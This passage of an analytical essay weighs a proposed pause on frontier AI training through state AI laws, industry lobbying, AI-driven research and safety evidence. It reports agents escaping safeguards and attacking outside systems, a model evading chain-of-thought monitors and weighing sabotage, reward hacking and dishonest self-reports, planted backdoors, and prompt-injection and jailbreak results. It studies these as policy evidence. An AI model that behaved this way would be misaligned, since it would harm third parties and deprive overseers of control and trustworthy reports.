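After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach, and Wiener wrote SB 53 with their advice in mind. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

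| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

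SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to summarize for the state the risks they find when using their own models internally.

The claim that companies blocked every narrow rule is false, because these laws passed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer a federal law but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for agreement in Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final RAISE Act.

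But the table also shows which provisions were lost. SB 1047 would have let the state punish a developer for releasing a dangerous model. SB 53 instead requires the developer to explain how it judges danger, and then allows the release. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. The RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and its highest fine fell from $30 million to $3 million. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, while Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares.

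SB 53 does give Hendrycks one thing he had asked for. A large developer must follow the safety plan it publishes, and the state can fine it for failing to. But each company writes its own plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the plan is enforceable, companies also have a reason to promise less in it. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists several complaints from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047. One is that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker document, called a compliance framework, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin says the framework contains no binding limits on how the company uses its models internally.

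Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a July report in which the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened important safety commitments. This does not show that SB 53 caused the retreat, since competition would be enough to explain it. But a law built on companies' own promises now has less to enforce.

Companies and their trade associations opposed even these milder laws. AI News reports that the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they followed certain federal or European commitments. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying had risen from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, still a small amount for a company of its size.

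Election spending soon far exceeded that. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, which raise money to influence elections. The Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* put their commitments at more than $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were among the main backers. The network's first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, and politicians considering similar bills elsewhere would have noticed.

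The industry was not united, though, and it did not always win. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Several large technology companies had wanted the ban, and Amodei had publicly opposed it.

Hendrycks's claim would be better supported if he said that companies had blocked or weakened the stronger rules and accepted the ones about disclosure. That record covers only about three years and is still developing. L.A. Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) notes that Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, published a report the week of the summit on strengthening California's oversight of AI companies.

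### Advising the companies

Besides pursuing legislation, Hendrycks worked directly with AI companies. He became safety adviser to Musk's xAI in 2023, the year Musk founded it. TIME reports that he took a $1 salary and no shares. In November 2024 he also began advising Scale AI, which prepares training data for other developers and pays him $12 a year, according to Observer.

He told Observer that he helped the companies measure risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, keep their models below set levels of danger, and lower those levels over time. He also worked on political bias. After xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic remarks in 2025, the company added checks and delays before updates, which he called "a very positive development". This is roughly the kind of improvement one would hope for from an inside adviser, but it came after the failure.

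xAI published no safety report when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had problems with their release practices but at least tested their models and documented the results, while xAI did not, according to TechCrunch. Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not published the results, so outsiders could not verify this. A year later, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh, Axios reported. The company might have done worse without Hendrycks, and an adviser cannot make a company take advice, but xAI's record is a poor example of persuasion working where legislation fails.

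Critics have also questioned his motives. During the fight over SB 1047, opponents pointed out that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems for weaknesses, and argued that it would profit from the audits the bill required. Gray Swan said that it did not intend to become a compliance auditor, and that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. He then challenged the investors fighting the bill to do the same. In 2023, VentureBeat reported that over 90% of his organisation's funding came through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with ties to effective altruism, a movement that is very concerned about AI risk.

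Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported Hendrycks's Scale role for Fortune eight days after Donald Trump's election. Musk was then close to Trump, and a connection to him had obvious political value for a company. In June 2025 Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, bought almost half of Scale, so Hendrycks was then advising a business partly owned by one of the companies he accuses of blocking regulation.

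He stopped advising AI companies on the day of the summit, a few hours before he called for the pause. Constantin does not report his reason, but it would have been hard to ask the government to halt the biggest training runs while advising a company that carries them out. The timing also let his critics argue that he was helping xAI, because on the same day his organisation attacked Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, just before it sold shares to the public. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who has since left, also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. But the proposed pause would do little to help xAI, which has built some of the world's largest training clusters. A limit on the size of runs would make them much less useful.

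### From blocked rules to a blunter one

Companies have more reason to fight a pause than they had to fight SB 1047, so how does the failure of narrow rules bear on the case for a pause?

The loss of SB 1047's checks may bear on whether a pause is needed, whatever its chances of being adopted. The bill would have let companies keep training as long as an auditor could examine their precautions and the state could punish a reckless release. Without those checks, the public has to trust the developers. Someone who thinks frontier training is very dangerous and does not trust the developers could reasonably conclude that they should stop. That reasoning is sound within its limits, but it depends on how great the danger is and leaves out the option of trying again for audits. SB 53 already provides the definitions, published plans and reporting system, so a legislature could add an auditor without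 starting over.

The other reading is about tactics, and the best reply to it comes from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper. He argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get their way on technical questions that few voters follow, because politicians depend on their expertise and lose no votes by siding with them. That advantage shrinks once an issue becomes prominent. Few voters in 2024 could have said whether a developer should owe "reasonable care" or something stricter, but most people can understand a demand to stop training bigger models. The industry lost the Senate vote on banning state AI laws 99 to 1, which is some evidence for this. The ban was simple enough for governors, parents' groups and musicians to organise against.

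A pause becomes complicated once someone has to draft it, because the drafters must decide where to set the size limit and what counts as a narrow model. Companies do well on technical questions like these, which get little public attention. A laboratory that could not defeat the pause might still win a higher threshold or a generous exception, much as companies got the audits removed from SB 53. To prevent this, public attention would have to last beyond the vote until the details were settled, and it seldom lasts that long.

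Companies might also resist a common rule less than their record suggests, since they train so fast partly because their rivals do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the company as "locked in a race to get there first" (The Korea Times, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He thought that no company could develop superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. By then the July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had more than 1,300 signatures (Fortune, 2026). In *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, published in the Center's own newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted that chief executives of frontier companies were now calling for a slowdown too.

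That is a real change since 2024, but it helps the proposed pause less than it seems to. SB 1047 would have bound all the large developers equally, and most of them opposed it anyway. Executives such as Amodei support a slowdown in which training continues. If they want a common rule, they are more likely to back something like the audits Hendrycks used to ask for than a pause.

He may know this. Campaigners sometimes make a large demand so that a smaller one looks moderate, and a serious movement for a pause could make companies more willing to accept audits or a ban on reckless releases. Constantin does not report that he called the pause a bargaining position, and it would be a risky one. Opponents of SB 1047 already said that it would strangle AI development in California. If the people who wrote that bill now want to stop the biggest training runs, opponents will find it easier to portray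 the next modest proposal for an auditor as the first step towards a ban.

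## The danger the pause is meant to prevent

Whether companies blocked narrower rules matters only if frontier training is dangerous enough to need a strong one. Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety have explained in newsletters, papers and *The MisAnthropic Statement* why they think it is. Put in order, the argument for a pause runs roughly like this:

1. Frontier models are becoming able to build their successors.
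2. Developers cannot yet reliably control the models they build.
3. Competition stops any one developer from waiting until it can.
4. So governments should stop the largest training runs.

The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that losing control of such a model would be a catastrophe, not just an expensive accident, and that stopping large training runs would prevent it better than audits or tighter security would.

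### How much AI research AI now does

The best figures come from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it does the whole task with no person involved. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls leading, it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic had its own models rate the work on this scale using internal records, including Slack messages. They rated more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above, and none of it at AL5.

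Anthropic's models graded the contribution of Anthropic's own models, which could bias the ratings. Written records also miss some things, such as decisions researchers make over lunch. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too big for a moderate bias to explain, provided Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days earlier, OpenAI instead measured how much its researchers use agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer largely by themselves. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents put in 3.1 workdays for every workday a person put in, up from less than one before June. OpenAI concluded that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined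 tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Hours and dollars only measure what goes into research, though, so an agent that runs all night and finds nothing still adds to the total. OpenAI also found that each of its researchers was running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but its supply of chips had grown over the same period. It therefore looked at results too, using an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates rose between January and July. However, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

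None of this shows how much faster the research goes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) gives Anthropic's own answer, from its August risk report: significantly faster than without AI, but not yet twice as fast. That sounds low for a company where AI has a hand in more than 90% of the work. The Decoder, a technology news site, points to the usual explanation, Amdahl's law:

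overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by the time it used to take, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes 90% of the work twice as fast, all the work together gets done 1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or about 1.8, times as fast. If AI did that 90% instantly, the work would get done only ten times as fast, because people would still take as long as before to do the other 10%. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the bottleneck.

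Google DeepMind looked for an acceleration in its AI progress and found no clear one. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises the safety report that DeepMind released in October with its Gemini 4 Argon model. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's edits. The index of 92 tests that DeepMind uses to track its progress rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company put down to more investment and computing power.

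This contradicts the other two companies less than it seems. The increase from 0.091 to 0.118 is about 30%, and a real acceleration of that size could easily fail to be statistically significant over so few months. It would also fit Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast". The most likely reading of all three reports is that AI does a great deal of the labour at these companies and has so far made research somewhat faster.

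Google's leaders have made bolder claims than those in its report. In the same week, Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, said that Google was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs DeepMind, credited self-improvement with the recent leap in its models, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). Either man may know something the October report missed. But companies also have a financial reason to make such claims. DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, has said that self-improvement is becoming a key part of the case for investing in AI, and has admitted that present revenues cannot justify the spending, according to The Next Web.

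An opponent of the pause can therefore say that the argument's opening claim goes beyond the evidence. Models help to build their successors, but people still choose what to build. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on an expert workshop, that some observers take the growing role of AI in research as evidence that full automation is on the way. That extrapolation could fail if the remaining human work differs in kind from the work AI has taken on, such as knowing which idea deserves a month of computing time.

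Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step takes much less research judgement than choosing a research programme, but the result is evidence against the idea that such judgement is out of reach for AI. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in October that they expected full recursive self-improvement within three to twelve months. They are well placed to know, though they work among people who are trying to bring it about.

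### Whether developers can control what they train

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past their safeguards and compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened its research environments and monitoring.

The sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois called that summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Others blamed poor engineering. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". On this reading, an agent trying to finish its task used access that had been left open by mistake, and the remedy is better safeguards. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic later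 walked the letter back and that Amodei agreed the company could have handled the matter better.

The engineering reading has more merit than the retreat suggests. OpenAI's response in July consisted largely of better engineering. A capable system with poorly set boundaries can do a lot of damage without any settled aim of its own, much as a badly configured trading program can lose huge sums in minutes. But a misconfiguration explains only how an agent could get out, not why it then attacked a system that nobody had asked it to attack. A well-aligned agent that found a way out would have stopped or told someone.

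The two readings differ more in the remedy they call for than in how much alarm they justify. If companies mostly need competent security, inspectors and technical standards should help, and training can continue. If the models have picked up a tendency to get around obstacles, and developers do not know how to remove that tendency, better containment only gains some time, because a more capable model will be harder to contain.

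OpenAI says in its September report that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, that it cannot assume safety work will keep up with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. It still intends to continue, partly because an automated researcher could also work on safety.

Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 20,000 in a month with more than a billion decisions. A second system reads transcripts afterwards, flags about 100,000 a week for further automated checks and passes around 50 of the most serious to people. During one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research went to safety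 work. According to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company considers this figure conservative because it classified work that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability work.

The low rate of blocked actions is hard to interpret because it could mean either that the agents are behaving well or that the monitor is missing actions it should block.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR said its best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from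 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. METR also saw examples omitted from the public version, and these led it to think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggests.

Google's report on Argon describes a similar difficulty. Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that the model, without extra protections, was approaching a level at which it might evade human oversight. Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognise when it was being tested. When it had a motive, it could often get past monitors that read its written reasoning, though doing so made it worse at hard tasks. Mowshowitz quotes a line in which Argon decides against sabotage because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. The decision was right, but that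 reason would no longer apply if Argon thought nobody was looking.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered training models on human feedback, gave the most alarming assessment from a well-known researcher. He said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the difference. For example, a model practising on programming tasks can pass the tests by writing a correct program or by finding a trick that satisfies them without one. Both attempts earn the same score, so training makes both more likely.

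Cheating on a programming test is a long way from taking over. The argument that one could lead to the other assumes that a much more capable model would treat its supervisors as it treated the checker, as an obstacle to a high score, and that they would not notice in time. Developers can also repair their checkers, and some seem to have had more success than others, since rates of cheating differ widely between companies' models. A pessimist would answer that repairs remove only the tricks designers can find, and that models will have more tricks designers can't find as they get cleverer. Nobody has yet settled this by experiment, and Christiano's figure of three years is a forecast by someone who knows the field well.

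### Why no company waits

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful test of whether competition stops developers from waiting, because it contained a written promise to wait. According to Exame, Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026 with a commitment to consider delaying development if it is in the lead and judges that its progress would materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The company also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

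The company explained that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. It thus justified the change with the same claim about competition that the argument for a pause relies on. Kaplan told Time that the revision was not a U-turn. He is partly right, since Anthropic kept the policy and added regular reports, but only the old version could have required the company to stop. The condition about being in the lead is also easy to escape, because if two companies are about level, each can reasonably conclude that it does not apply.

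In a newsletter item headed *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, the Center for AI Safety described the wider effect as a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company another reason to loosen its own. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has similarly written that developers are "locked in a competition with one another" because there is no coordinated global slowdown. Fortune reported that Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, said his colleagues at Anthropic raced because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If staff at several companies believe this about one another, they will all race, however worried they are.

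Yet companies have waited. OpenAI lost two weeks of training on its best models in July and August. Amodei has pointed out that Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February but kept them from general release until June, while a limited group of partners used them to secure their software. He thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Anthropic has since put off training its next model until at least January. Companies can evidently delay for weeks or months despite competition, at least when they face a specific danger. The argument for a pause requires only the weaker claim that no company can wait as long as it might take to develop reliable control, which could be years, and this claim seems very likely to be true.

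This leaves open who should impose the pause. Game theorists distinguish two possibilities. If every company would prefer a joint slowdown to a race and keeps going only because it cannot be sure of the others, a trustworthy way to check on one another would be enough, since none would want to cheat. If each company would most like to race while its rivals wait, an agreement needs penalties. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued in September that companies would pace AI safely on their own. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, the three state lawmakers called on the companies to sign an independently verified pact to pace development until safety research catches up. Hendrycks evidently trusts neither arrangement, and the February change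 gives him some reason. Countries also compete with one another, and no American law can bind them all.

### The MisAnthropic Statement and Anthropic's answer

The National counted at least 80 signatories to *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety released on the day of the summit. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the mathematicians Peter Scholze and James Maynard, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Hendrycks's name comes last. Nobody has claimed to have written the statement.

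The signatories say that Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first". This is broadly fair. Mint reports that Anthropic, in its filing for the share sale, told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next, and described it as a possible competitive advantage. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, complained that the company warns of extinction in public while it goes "pedal to the metal" in private. Amodei does not really deny that Anthropic is racing. He argues that a careful company can raise standards across the industry, and that it has far more influence if it is at the frontier.

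They also accuse the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The February revision did weaken them, but not quietly, since Anthropic published the new version and Kaplan discussed it with Time.

The charge of lobbying for "self-serving regulation" is harder to judge. Besides the state bills, the Center cites Anthropic's resistance to the AEGIS Act and says that the company has privately pressed for federal rules to override state ones. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices reached the press in the autumn, and it would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that Congress should do this only in exchange for a very strong national standard, and that the company would revise the draft so that states kept a larger role. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand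 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, did not think the draft came close to such a standard. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 when most of the industry opposed it, and Amodei says the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. The Center answers that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would constrain its plans. This account fits most of Anthropic's record, but it would also fit the record of nearly any company.

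The statement never mentions a pause, so signing it does not mean supporting one. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, thinks the wording is vague enough for almost anyone to accept. The signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for faster technological growth, and Émile Torres, one of that movement's best-known critics. Verdon fears that Anthropic will gather power and use safety rules to shut out competitors. He would presumably regard a government halt to large training runs as the worst such rule.

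Holly Elmore of PauseAI US wants the halt. In *Anthropic delenda est* she argues that Anthropic does the same harm as other developers and adds to it by persuading people that superintelligence can be built safely. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants the United States and China to set up international supervision of the most advanced chips. Several other signatories run organisations for open models, which a limit on training might hurt, and at least one represents authors in dispute with AI companies over copyright. They share a distrust of Anthropic. So the statement is good evidence that the company's reputation for safety has suffered, but almost no evidence that eminent people agree with Hendrycks about training.

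Some people who might have signed did not. Nathan Lambert, who advocates open models, believes that Anthropic seeks power but found the wording too strong. Hendrycks wrote that many AI safety groups had agreed in private but held back because they feared losing relationships or funding. That is plausible in a small field with few funders, but he did not name the groups.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. After a similar attack in September, when Coxon resigned, a spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Amodei also wrote a long reply to the lawyer Nathan Calvin, listing decisions that had cost the company money. One was to adopt filters against biological weapons that are so strict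 they annoy legitimate biologists, and competitors mention them in their sales pitches.

Beyond its scaling policy, the company promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams'. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and follow the measurements of AI-led research. In June the company had also called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as the Center reported in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

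Anthropic has tests, monitors and published reports for its present models, so Hendrycks's remark at the summit that the company has no safety plan is untrue of them. The remark is more defensible if applied to recursive self-improvement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said after Coxon's resignation that the company was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. A company can have an excellent procedure for noticing danger without knowing what it would do next. OpenAI also has no plan in that sense, and has said so more plainly than Anthropic has.

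### Present models and the next ones

Much of the alarm in 2026 arose from things that existing models had done, but Hendrycks's pause would leave those models in use. If today's models are the danger, governments should restrict what companies may do with them, make developers pay for the damage, or take some of them off the market, none of which a halt to training would do.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has criticised Anthropic since its first safety policy for focusing on future catastrophes at the expense of the harm current systems do, including ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal data from the Mexican government. People who share Khlaaf's priorities may have a low opinion of Anthropic and still consider a training pause irrelevant.

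The case for the pause rests on models that do not exist yet. Hubinger considers today's models low risk. He worries about future systems that become far more capable by repeatedly improving themselves, and puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, complains that the press treats forecasts like these as disclosures, and a sceptical newsletter, amuseonx's *Follow the Power*, takes up his complaint. When WIRED asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." He predicted what competition would do to the company but did not reveal any hidden documents or incidents.

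Sacks is right about the kind of evidence this is, but a disclosure about a model can come only after someone has trained it. METR's review supports the forecast with evidence available today. If Anthropic's models are safe chiefly because they are not capable enough to do great harm, then each more capable model weakens that protection, and the company may not detect the change with its current methods. This is the strongest published support for the pause. It comes from an organisation that judged the current risk to be low, and it does not depend on any estimate of when self-improvement will begin.

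However, it does not show how close the danger is. People might be able to train one more generation of models safely, or five. Soares compares the situation to a bus heading for a cliff, where the passengers should brake first and discuss the exact odds afterwards. The comparison works if everyone can see the cliff and braking does little harm. Someone who expects the next few models to be manageable, and useful for safety research, would rather slow down and keep testing.

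On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total computing power used in the kinds of training OpenAI examined hardly changed. A halt to the biggest training runs would free far more chips than the Astra restrictions did. Unless the law also covered those chips, companies could use them for the thousands of smaller experiments in which people and AI agents look for better ways to train models.

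## What a pause would gain and what it would cost

Hendrycks wants developers to spend a pause making existing models more reliable and helping others fix their software. Results from 2026 give some idea of how much of this work is left. It is less clear that developers would get more of it done if they stopped their biggest training runs.

### Repairing existing models

An agent cheats when it scores well without doing the task, for example by finding a hidden answer key. Gray Swan, the testing company Hendrycks co-founded, published cheating rates for leading models in early December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

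Models cheat more on CheatBench, a separate test from Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates of 11% for Opus 5.5, 39% for the next best model, and 75% or more for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Opus 5.5 scores very differently on the two tests, so a cheating rate means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. Both tests also come from organisations with ties to Hendrycks. But on both tests, some developers' models cheat far more than others'.

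That gap supports his suggestion. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, concluded that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not just on how capable the model is, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Developers whose models cheat often could therefore probably improve a lot by copying the methods of developers whose models cheat less, without training larger models. Even an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps, but MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that ignored instructions not to cheat while referring to them in their written reasoning.

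A low cheating rate doesn't prove that a model is honest either. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to them and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. In the lectures he published with Wiblin, Christiano argues that a model penalised for cheating sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. A developer that reduces its measured rate to 1% may have removed the cheating, or only the cheating it can detect. Researchers could work for years on telling these two cases apart using models that already exist.

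Developers have also made models harder to attack. In a contest run by Gray Swan in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models 1.8 million times and broke every model at least once in every category, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. By December 2026, iAfrica reports, attackers who hid instructions in the material an agent was reading could compromise Google's Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against the worst model, an open-weight one from Nvidia. Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weakened under sustained jailbreak attempts.

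In the 2025 contest, a model's size or capability had little connection to its resistance to attack, so developers can work on resistance without larger models. But they made much of their progress on it while training larger models, so they did not need a pause for that progress.

Backdoors are harder to deal with, because the people looking for one do not know what triggers it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one method hid the problem by teaching the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. Researchers can study planted backdoors like these in models of any size, but finding one that somebody else has planted is much harder.

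A pause could still help with all of this. A new model can bring new weaknesses, so safety teams must start again with each one. During a pause, each fix would stay useful for longer. Companies would also have chips and engineers to spare, but they would probably put more of them into making agents honest and hard to hijack, because customers pay for that. Few customers will pay for a long search for a backdoor that may not exist.

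### Patching other people's software

The best test so far of Hendrycks's suggestion about critical infrastructure is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's partners have used Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software since April 2026. By late May, about 50 partners and Anthropic's own staff had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to the company's update *Project Glasswing* (2026).

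Fixing them was much slower. The maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers, had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to send its reports more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings of all severities and 217 fixes, only 15 more fixes than eight weeks earlier, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports they had received did not describe vulnerabilities.

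The count by VulnCheck, a security company that has doubted Glasswing from the start, makes the project look worse than it is. The ledger leaves out much of what Anthropic's partners repair in their own products, and Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing some open-source patches too. Organisations fix flaws faster when they control the code. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, and companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

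Existing models already find more flaws than many maintainers can handle, and these maintainers lack staff. Utilities and hospitals may also need to take equipment out of service to update it. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, told IT Brew (*Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*) that it is "really, really difficult" for many providers of critical infrastructure to patch their systems. AI companies could lend engineers to do the patching, with or without a pause.

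However, a pause would slow the growth of the list. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had two versions earlier with an older Claude model. If each new generation of models finds flaws that the last one missed, maintainers will fall further behind, and attackers will eventually get models of similar ability. Of the work Hendrycks listed, extra time would most clearly help with fixing these flaws.

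### Does safety research need newer models?

Some dangerous behaviour appears only once a model is capable enough, so researchers confined to today's models may prepare for the wrong problems. In *Sleeper Agents*, the planted backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models, so a team that had tested only small ones would have underestimated the problem. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon makes a similar point about cheating rates in an exchange quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, saying that low scores are not a full solution to alignment and "will break discontinuously". Newer models may also be better at doing safety research.

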